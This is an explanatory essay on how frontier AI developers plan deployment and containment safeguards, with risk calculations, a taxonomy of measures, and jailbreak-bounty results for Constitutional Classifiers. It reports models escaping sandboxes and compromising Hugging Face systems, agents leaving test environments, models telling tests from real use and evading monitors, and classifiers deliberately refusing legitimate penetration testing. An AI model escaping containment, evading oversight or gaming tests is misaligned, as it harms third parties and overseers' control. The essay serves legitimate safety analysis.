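# Deployment and containment measures for frontier AI models, and how to judge whether they are well specified

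## What are these measures for, and why are they planned in advance?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its weights store what it has learned. They are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer, and can retrain it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

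Frontier AI companies publish frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit severe risks. Most of the protections in these frameworks are either deployment measures, which limit harm from the use of a model, or containment measures, which protect the model's weights from theft and keep the model inside the environment it is meant to run in.

Frameworks mostly leave bias, misinformation and privacy to other policies. Anthropic's first framework (2023) set the threshold for harm at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists three dangers as the most common: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Many developers add chemical,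 radiological and nuclear weapons to the first, and half of the twelve frameworks cover the third. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the same three as the ones the main companies track. Automated research is included because a model that can do an expert researcher's work could speed up the arrival of every other dangerous ability. Fewer frameworks deal with loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its overseers or copying itself to other servers. Naver and xAI name this danger explicitly, and Google DeepMind covers it under "misalignment".

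This is no longer just a problem for future models, though it was reasonable to call it one as late as 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a case of lost control, in which models in internal tests got out of their intended environment and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging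 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

### The if-then plan

Nearly all frameworks are based on a conditional promise. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are.

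The primer works through the example of a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "if" condition is met when a model would give a malicious person with a college education, but no deep expertise, a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon; the primer suggests more than 10%. The "then" requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and to store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it. Both are needed because someone who obtains the weights can train the model not to refuse, and securing the weights does not help if the public service gives the same advice to anyone who asks.

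Part of the plan's appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models within a year can sign the same commitment as people who think such models will never arrive, because the second group believes it will require little beyond some testing.

The evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, now METR, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September of that year. A month later, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of nine practices. The first is the if-then plan, which it calls "responsible capability scaling". The UK government announced that sixteen companies had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Four more companies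 joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the latest revision of Anthropic's policy, notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks.

### Tolerance, threshold and target

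An if-then promise does not explain why capability X should call for protections Y rather than weaker or stronger ones. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses concepts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to answer this question.

Campos and colleagues begin with the risk tolerance, the most risk that a developer or a society will accept. Ideally it is a probability and a severity per year. If the severity can't be quantified, a described scenario can replace it, such as no more than a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The US Federal Aviation Administration has a precise tolerance for aviation of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Campos and colleagues think regulators should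 set the tolerance for AI too, through a democratic process. When they wrote, no regulator had done so, and no developer had stated its own tolerance in this form.

Nobody can directly measure a model's yearly probability of causing a catastrophe, so the tolerance has to be translated into two things that people can measure. The first is the model's dangerous ability, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. The score at which stronger protection becomes necessary is the capability threshold (risk managers call the underlying measurement a key risk indicator). The second is the strength of the protections, such as how often users get past a model's refusals or how capable a thief the company's security can stop. The level that protections must reach is the control target, which the literature calls a key control indicator threshold. The risk that remains with the protections in place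 is the residual risk. When a model crosses the capability threshold, its protections must meet the control target so that the residual risk stays under the tolerance. If the developer cannot meet the target, Campos and colleagues want development to stop until it can.

Tolerance, threshold and target are not three free choices. Write *R*(*k*, *c*) for the residual risk of a model with capability *k* under controls of strength *c*. It rises with *k* and falls with *c*, and the plan requires that

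*R*(*k*, *c*) ≤ *T*,

where *T* is the tolerance. Fix any two of the three quantities and the limit on the third follows. Some invented figures make this concrete:

- **Tolerance and capability fixed.** Without protection, a model carries an 8% yearly chance of some catastrophe, and the tolerance is 1%. The controls must remove at least seven-eighths of the risk.
- **Tolerance and controls fixed.** The best available controls remove only half of the risk. The developer must stop at a model whose unprotected risk is 2%.
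- **Capability and controls fixed.** The developer builds the 8% model anyway, with controls that remove half of the risk. It has thereby accepted a risk of 4% a year, whatever tolerance it had announced.

Campos and colleagues consider the second case the usual one in practice. Few protections work against the gravest risks, so the main thing a developer can vary is how capable a model it builds. The third case applies to a company that states no risk tolerance. Its choice of protections still implies one, but outsiders have no good way to work out what it is.

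Campos and colleagues give a fictional example that combines all three quantities. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the chance of $500 million or more in economic damage under 1% a year. (The printed text has damages "below $500M", which is evidently a slip.) Security level 3 comes from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, which defines each level by the strongest attacker it should stop.

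The figures illustrate the form of a complete commitment and don't come from a study. To get real ones, a developer would break an attack scenario into steps and have experts make estimates for each. For example, the experts might estimate which task a model would have to master to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large listed company by ten percentage points. These tasks would form a benchmark whose scores are linked to real-world harm, though Campos and colleagues concede that such links are still hard to establish. The example is also incomplete as a plan for cyber risk, because security level 3 protects the weights from theft but doesn't stop a customer from using the model to attack someone else's network. A full plan would set a deployment target for the same threshold.

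Existing frameworks fall short of this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that their thresholds are still largely qualitative, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that identify the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. Even with numerical thresholds, a developer whose risk model connected the three quantities wrongly could fully meet its control target and still run a risk far above its tolerance.

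### Why the plan comes before the danger

Other industries largely learned safety by responding to accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, doubt that AI developers can safely wait for a model to do something dangerous before they respond, because some of the harms in question are irreversible or global and would leave little chance to learn from a first mistake. Stolen weights pose the same problem on a smaller scale, because a company cannot recall a stolen copy of a model the way it can withdraw a faulty product.

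The more practical reason is time. Campos and colleagues argue that strong containment takes so long to build that work must start before the final training run. Security is only as good as its weakest point, so it depends on many practices at once, from isolated storage to programmes against disloyal staff. A company cannot set these up in the weeks between a worrying test result and a launch. They are also needed before launch, because a thief can take a model that is still in training, and a model can cause harm while only the developer's own staff are using it. Most of the planning can be done without the finished model. A developer can set its risk tolerance, model the risks, fix thresholds and targets, and forecast from the planned computing power which thresholds the new model will probably cross. Only the measurement of the model itself and the open-ended search for unforeseen dangers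 have to wait.

Those forecasts can be badly wrong. In remarks for the UK's 2023 summit, Anthropic compared the situation to a car industry in which any new model might unexpectedly develop a dangerous power, such as the ability to fire a rocket boost. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the model that escaped could do, and so was not running its new monitoring on it. OpenAI then paused about two weeks of training, put its largest run on hold and began rewriting its framework, most of which dated from December 2023. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.

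The usual defence against surprises is a margin. The UK government suggested setting deliberately low "buffer" thresholds, so that protections are in place before a model reaches the level that matters. But a buffer helps only if the tests detect the capability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

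Planning in advance can also help a company resist commercial pressure. The pressure to cut corners is greatest when a model is finished and its release date is near, and a company that settled its requirements a year earlier has something to hold itself to. Such promises can be withdrawn, however. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause whenever its protections fell behind its models' capabilities, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent. Both accounts may be true. A written plan can help a safety team resist pressure from its own sales department, but it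 helps much less against pressure from rival companies. The Carnegie Endowment primer warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities and that regulation would have to follow.

A more basic objection is that nobody can write good rules for models that do not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in its first policy, which compared the exercise to building an aeroplane in flight. It tried to limit the guesswork by defining only the next level of danger in detail and promising to define the one after that before reaching it. The Carnegie primer accepts that some of today's commitments will come to look ill-conceived. Its best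 reply to the objection is that many different dangers call for the same protections. Strong security for the weights is useful whether the eventual threat is a pathogen, a cyberattack or something that no framework lists, so a developer can start on it before knowing which threat will emerge.

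## What separates a deployment measure from a containment measure?

Campos and colleagues divide protections into three groups. They define containment measures as largely information security measures that control who has access to the model. Their examples are extreme isolation of the systems that store the weights, strict allow-listing (computers run only approved software) and advanced programmes against disloyal insiders. To guard against loss of control, containment also includes confining an agentic model, which is one that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line.

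Deployment measures reduce the risks of using the model, whether a person misuses it or the model causes an accident. Examples include filters on what customers' software sends to the model and gets back, safety fine-tuning (extra training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests) and "know your customer" rules like those banks follow.

Assurance processes, the third group, produce positive evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities will not cause harm of its own accord.

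The first two definitions overlap. A customer check controls who has access to the model, which fits the wording for containment, yet Campos and colleagues list it under deployment. Asking how the harm would arrive settles most such cases. Deployment measures guard against harm through access that the developer granted, and containment measures guard against harm through access that nobody granted. A customer check is a deployment measure because it helps the developer decide whom to let in. A model leaving its environment falls under containment even if no human intruder takes part, because it has reached systems that nobody opened to it.

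The test sorts measures by whether they address permitted or unauthorized access to the model, and one attacker can try both. An employee who asks the company's chatbot for help with a cyberattack is using permitted access. If the same employee copies the weights to a private drive without authorization, a filter on the chatbot's answers will not prevent it.

| Measure | Route it guards | Class | If an outsider holds the weights |
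|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training: the model learns to decline dangerous requests | Permitted | Deployment | Present, but the holder can train it away |
| Output filters: separate software blocks dangerous answers | Permitted | Deployment | Gone |
| Customer checks: the developer verifies who is asking | Permitted | Deployment | Gone |
| Trusted-user exemptions: vetted users get help that others cannot | Permitted | Deployment, deliberately loosened | Irrelevant |
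| Staged release: a small group gets the model first | Permitted | Deployment | Gone |
| Weight encryption: a copied file is useless without the key | Not granted | Containment | Has failed, if the holder can run the model |
| Insider monitoring: security staff look for theft or sabotage by colleagues | Not granted | Containment | Too late for this copy |
| Staff access limits: few employees can reach the weights | Not granted | Containment | Too late for this copy |
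| Sandboxing: the model runs in a closed-off environment | Not granted | Containment | Gone, unless the holder builds a new one |
| Removal of dangerous training data: the model never learns certain material | Both | Both | Works until someone supplies the material |

Sorting measures this way makes it easy to spot a route that a plan leaves open. It also separates two kinds of target, and a good result on one is no evidence about the other route. For deployment, Campos and colleagues suggest measuring how easily users can jailbreak a model (get help its safeguards are meant to prevent). For containment, they suggest security levels, which outside auditors should confirm.

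### Measures that guard both routes

The last row of the table is the hardest to classify, because removing certain virology papers from the training data makes the model less useful to both a malicious customer and a thief. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports emerging evidence that this kind of work can build strong safeguards into a model, though the experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

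Removing data mainly lowers the model's capability. The removal should count only once, but a developer might cite it both as the reason its model scores below a capability threshold and as one of the controls that would make a higher score acceptable.

A model can also regain knowledge that was left out of its original training. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could repurpose AI safety methods, notes that this can happen if someone later teaches the model the information or gives it the material to read. Campos and colleagues give a similar example of a danger that early risk models could miss. Once models could read long documents, they could help with biological weapons by using knowledge they took in during a conversation. A customer who uploads the missing papers is on the permitted route, so the developer still needs filters there.

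Distillation is also hard to classify. Someone who distils a model trains a new one on its answers, and so can imitate the model without stealing its weights. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a 日本時事新聞 news account of OpenAI's current safeguards, reports that the company searches for customers who do this, as well as those who misuse its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Searching for distillers is a deployment measure by the route test, because their questions all come through permitted accounts, but it protects much the same thing as weight security does. A company could meet a demanding target for preventing weight theft and still have much of its model's ability copied through distillation.

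Monitoring can be a deployment measure or a containment measure, depending on where it is used. On a public service, it is mostly meant to detect customers with bad intentions, while in a research environment it is meant to detect a model accessing systems it should not. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access it was not meant to have. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, that a person began to review the alert three minutes later, and that the company stopped the work after two and a half hours. Here monitoring served as a second layer of containment after the first had failed. The detection was quick, but two and a half hours is a long time for a capable model to stay online. A plan that lists only "monitoring" leaves unclear whether it is meant to detect misuse by customers or help contain the model.

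Alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developer intends, also serves both deployment and containment. A well-aligned model should be less likely to help an attacker or try to leave its sandbox.

Containment addresses only some forms of loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include a model evading its developer's controls and autonomous conduct that would count as extortion or theft if a human did it. An agent whose developer has given it an email account could blackmail someone without crossing any boundary, so sandboxing would not help. The protections against this are limits on what agents may do in ordinary use, checks on their actions and better training, all of which are deployment measures.

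### Other ways to divide the field

METR uses a similar pair of categories in its comparison of twelve frameworks. "Model weight security" keeps unauthorised people from getting the weights, and "model deployment mitigations" keep them from using the model's dangerous capabilities. All twelve frameworks had deployment mitigations, and all but Naver's had weight security. The division makes it easy to see whether a company has neglected protection against theft. But it has no obvious place for a sandbox, because a model can break out of its environment without anybody taking the weights. That omission was small in December 2025, but it looked larger after July 2026, when OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems.

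The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates safety mitigations from security mitigations. This is close to the split between deployment and containment, and it matches how companies organise their staff, since the people who train models to refuse are rarely the people who protect servers. An escaping model falls under both categories, because its behaviour is a safety problem and it crosses a security boundary. If a company divides that problem between its safety and security teams, neither may plan for the whole of it.

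GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues published in August 2026, sorts five practices into three levels:

- **Model level:** filtering the training data, and techniques applied after the main training.
- **Deployment level:** monitoring and access control.
- **Governance level:** evaluations before release, which inform decisions about whether and how to release a model.

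This scheme usefully separates the safeguards a developer builds into a model from those it puts around the model. Only the built-in safeguards are copied along with the weights. The scheme covers misuse by non-state actors, but it is incomplete because its five practices do not include weight security. Attackers who steal the weights avoid two of the five, monitoring and access control, altogether. Evaluations differ from the other practices because they reduce risk only if the developer acts on the results. OpenAI did so when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports.

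The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, similarly separates model-level from system-level mitigations. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) explicitly excludes organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. Bengio and colleagues cover safer development and controls during deployment, but they also include a category that the company-centred schemes lack, for monitoring the wider AI ecosystem. It includes tools that trace where content came from or detect that a model produced it. These tools can still be somewhat useful once a model is outside its developer's control.

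In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* instead divided the subject into three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model in their daily work, it relies on alignment, classifiers (software that recognises dangerous requests or actions) and monitoring. For external deployment, it adds investigations after the fact.

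This is the best of these schemes for seeing when a protection has to be ready, and it shows that the same model needs different protection in different places. It is less helpful on theft, because a thief may want the weights at any stage. The four layers of defence that 日本時事新聞 describes (alignment, isolation, blocking and monitoring) deal instead with what the model does and what its users ask of it. A developer's plan could reasonably use the stages to decide when to act and the routes to decide what to guard against.

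### When the weights leave the developer

Deployment measures depend on containment. Filters, account monitoring and access rules run on the developer's servers, which someone with a copy of the weights does not need. Refusal training is a weak obstacle to anyone who can retrain the model.

*Position* rates what it takes to change each layer of control. Changing the controls that act while a model runs needs only access to the running system, little or moderate computing power and modest skill. Changing what the model learned in safety training needs the weights and moderate to high resources. Undoing data filtering by retraining from scratch needs the whole training pipeline and a very large amount of computing power. The ratings are meant to show how easily censors could take over each layer, but they also show roughly what a thief gains by stealing the weights. The thief can run the model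 without the runtime controls and can attack its safety training. Reversing data filtering by retraining would still take a very large amount of computing power, but teaching the model only the missing material takes fewer resources, so data filtering is not secure either.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let *u* be the yearly risk from a model with no protection, *d* the risk with working deployment measures, and *p* the chance that the weights leak. If any leak happens at the start of the year, the residual risk is about

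(1 − *p*)*d* + *pu*.

Suppose the earlier hypothetical model, with an unprotected risk of 8% and a tolerance of 1%, has deployment measures that cut the risk to 0.4% and a 10% chance of leaking. The total risk is then 1.16%, which exceeds the tolerance, and 0.8 points of it come from the possible leak. Even perfect deployment measures would leave those 0.8 points. Reducing the chance of a leak to 2% would lower the total to about 0.55%. This calculation probably understates the risk from theft because it assumes thieves are no more dangerous than the general public, when people who steal a model presumably have a use for it.

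Open-weight release, in which a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, sets *p* to 1. It fits the route test awkwardly because everyone has been granted access, so any harm arrives by the permitted route, but the developer no longer runs a service on which to enforce its rules. By choosing to give up containment, the developer also loses most of its deployment measures. The only measures left are whatever safeguards it built into the model and the decision whether to publish at all.

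Publishing the weights is compatible with an if-then plan if the model's risk without protections is below the tolerance. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* argues for a similar graded approach, in which developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be kept in check. That evidence also has to hold for the future. Campos and colleagues point out that better prompting and new external tools can make a model significantly more capable without further training. A developer that sees this happen to a model on its own servers can add protections or withdraw it, but it cannot reverse a decision to publish weights.

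### Use inside the company

Models in research and testing also depend heavily on containment, because they often run with few deployment measures. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that some have not finished their safety training. Testers sometimes reduce the safeguards on others on purpose, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. OpenAI says that the models in the Hugging Face incident were running with reduced safeguards for this reason. Preventing harm therefore depended mostly on isolating the models, and the isolation failed.

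According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives two further reasons for strict control at this stage. Research can involve larger set-ups than the public ever uses, such as 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. There have also been escapes other than the Hugging Face case. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents left their test environments.

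This argument does not fit the everyday work of OpenAI's staff, though people often extend it to all use inside a company. Employees use the model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. To compensate, it applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses in the public version, and monitors everything its frontier models do. Containment is looser at this stage than in research, so safety depends more on alignment and deployment measures. A model that can change a company's code and infrastructure could also weaken the systems that protect its weights.

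Older rules were less strict. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards against misuse before the company deployed a model with "High" capability, and suitable security controls during development. It required safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only at the "Critical" level. If "deployment" means release to outsiders, the company's own staff could have used a High model for months with its weights secured but no required safeguards against misuse. Readers of a framework therefore need to know whether "deployment" includes internal use.

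Companies also differed in whether outside testers finished their safety tests before broad internal deployment. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said the testers had finished only afterwards. Another said it had completed the external tests for cyberattack skills, awareness of being tested and scheming (the model covertly pursuing its own aims) beforehand. These answers predate the incidents of 2026 and may no longer describe either company.

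### Assurance processes

Deployment and containment measures both work by creating obstacles, which a sufficiently capable model might get past. Campos and colleagues argue that capability tests also stop being useful at some point. A test can help show that a model is safe as long as the model cannot do something dangerous, but once it can, the developer needs evidence that it won't. An assurance process is meant to provide that evidence. The route test does not cover assurance processes, because they close neither route.

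Alignment training changes how a model behaves, while an assurance process gives people grounds to believe that the change worked. Campos and colleagues mention two possible sources of such grounds. One is interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, if it becomes good enough to detect deception reliably. The other is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. They suggest measuring progress in interpretability by the percentage of a network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer to a set standard. But even a high percentage could be misleading if the dangerous behaviour depended on the components that remained unexplained.

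In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no process that gave strong guarantees for large language models, although some researchers were working towards weaker ones. Little had changed by late 2026. OpenAI called full safety cases for training, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, an "aspirational north star". It doubted they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In November it wrote that research did not yet allow it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

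The closest current equivalent is the set of tests OpenAI runs before a model leaves the sandbox. Some check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past coding work to measure how the model tends to behave, or check whether its written reasoning would reveal an intention to cheat. These tests are useful, but they only sample the model's behaviour, and they lose much of their value if the model can distinguish a test from real work.

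Campos and colleagues accept that developers cannot apply methods that do not exist, so they ask for a credible plan to develop them that states its assumptions. Their rule for missing controls still applies in the meantime. If a model has reached the level at which only an assurance process would keep the risk within tolerance, development has to wait until such a process exists.

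## How do deployment measures work, and how is their strength measured?

Suppose a customer of a public AI service asks the model for help with one step in making a chemical weapon. Several layers of protection are meant to prevent the model from giving that help. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the Swiss cheese model from accident research, which compares each layer to a slice with holes in it. A harmful request succeeds only where the holes in all the slices line up.

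### What the model knows and what it refuses

The first layer, filtering the training data, takes effect before anyone uses the model. It adds no delay to responses and causes no refusals, but it also withholds the removed knowledge from researchers with legitimate reasons for asking. Filtering suits dangers that depend on narrow, specialised facts. It suits hacking poorly, because a model that can repair software already has much of the skill needed to attack it. Filtering can fail even if nobody gives the model the missing material, because the model may work out the answer from general science.

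A model that knows the answer may still decline to give it. In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for safe responses to dangerous requests and for helpful responses to harmless ones. This adds almost no computation when the model handles a request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safety score of 0.998 out of 1 on the most severe biology requests, up from 0.943 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for not refusing harmless biology requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978, doubling the shortfall from a perfect score. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a stricter refusal policy, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk.

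Refusal training fails when a jailbreak puts a request in a form the training did not prepare the model for, so developers add protections that do not depend on the model's own judgement.

### Classifiers that check requests and answers

Classifiers are often smaller language models. An input classifier checks the customer's message. An output classifier checks the answer while the model writes it and can stop it partway.

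OpenAI's system for Astra has two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a guarded subject. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns the answer to a threat category and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that track patterns in Astra's internal activity. These pause the answer while a separate check runs, so a customer with a harmless question may notice a delay.

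The developer can also send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of blocking it. When the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag a request, it goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that, as a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. If the classifiers flag a request by mistake, the customer still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

Some refusals of legitimate work are deliberate. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups and has its classifiers block two of them. One group is plainly malicious work, such as ransomware. The other includes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems to find weak points. Better classifiers would still refuse this legitimate work, because Anthropic chose to block it.

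Classifiers fail when an attacker makes dangerous content look harmless to the software while keeping it useful to a person. They can also fail because of bugs in the surrounding software. In Anthropic's first large test, one apparently successful attack was due to a bug that let participants receive a little more text after the classifier had flagged the content.

### The Constitutional Classifiers experiments

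That test is part of the best-documented series of experiments on this layer, which covers Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training uses these rules to write thousands of example requests and answers, both permitted and forbidden. Anthropic varies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and imitating known jailbreaks, and then uses them to train an input classifier and an output classifier. If a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate new training data.

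Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a field. To succeed, participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants together spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

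In an automated test of improved classifiers trained on the chemical weapons rules, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

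These results belong to different systems, so they can't be combined into one claim. The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attack also refused 44% of traffic. A public demonstration in February 2025 gave a better idea of how a system built with the new technique would fare against people. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers. Anthropic repaired nothing during the week, and an automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real criminal would have to find out by trying the instructions.

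*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successors. The first change was an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the question and so can recognise a harmful answer that looks harmless on its own. It was harder to get past but needed 50% more computation. The researchers then put a classifier that needs less computation in front, which checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the guarded model already produces as it writes. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which averages the probe's score with that of a full classifier.

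| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing overhead (earlier design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design: separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

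A "high-risk" jailbreak here is one that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one such jailbreak, after 30 hours of work. None found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions.

The final system clearly uses less computing, but its gain in strength over the two intermediate systems is much less certain, because the evidence is that testers found only one high-risk jailbreak. If the final system had been as weak as the earlier design, testers would have been expected to find about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it had been as strong as the two-stage cascade, that chance would have been about 50%. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they are not, and Cunningham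 and colleagues also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds. The fall in refusals needs similar caution, because the paper compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, while its own version of the earlier design already refused only 0.073%.

Some attackers are also stronger than bounty hunters. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though Cunningham and colleagues note that they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

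### Accounts, trusted customers and repairs

A customer whose request fails can try again later or split the project into steps that each look acceptable. Account-level monitoring is meant to catch this by looking for patterns over time. When an OpenAI account passes a set level of risk, an automated system reviews it in more depth, and sometimes a person does too. These reviews take staff time and require the company to look across a customer's conversations. They fail when the customer spreads the work over several accounts, or when the developer cannot tell who is making the requests. A business that offers Astra to its own users may attach an identifier to each one, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

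OpenAI also monitors what Astra does as an agent, in case the model causes harm that no customer requested. The system checks the model's written reasoning and its actions, and can pause or end a conversation. The system runs while Astra works, so a harmful action may be over before the system intervenes. Some requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so the system can't link them or pause them automatically. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI told it to.

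Customer checks assess the person making a request rather than the request itself. Through OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, a vetted security researcher can get help that Astra would otherwise refuse. In one set of tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that attackers could use a flaw) without the programme and 92% with it. Access is still limited, since even with the programme Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar arrangement, in which the company releases one model in two forms and adds safeguards to Fable, the form for general use.

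Trusted access means delay and paperwork for legitimate users, and some of them will never apply. It typically fails when a criminal uses a trusted person's account or a trusted person goes beyond the approved work. OpenAI requires extra account security from individual members and continues to monitor them.

The last layer, enforcement and repair, deals with what the others missed. OpenAI may restrict an account, move it to stricter refusals, or ban it. The company concedes that this enforcement is coarse, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. Repair means finding out how a jailbreak worked, changing the model or its classifiers, and rerunning old attacks to check that they still fail. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme for this. It is also working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks, and Anthropic has published a draft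 severity scale. Enforcement and repair both depend on somebody noticing the problem, and neither can take back an answer that the customer has already copied.

### Quantities that a control target could use

The most common measure of strength is the **attack success rate**, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. It depends heavily on which attempts the tester counts. Sharma and colleagues report that attacks on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had refusal training but no classifiers succeeded about 14% of the time in one test and 86% in another. The tests used different releases of the model and different grading, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in the attacks. In the first test, participants had reworded their questions so much that even a model with no safety training gave detailed enough answers only 16% of the time.

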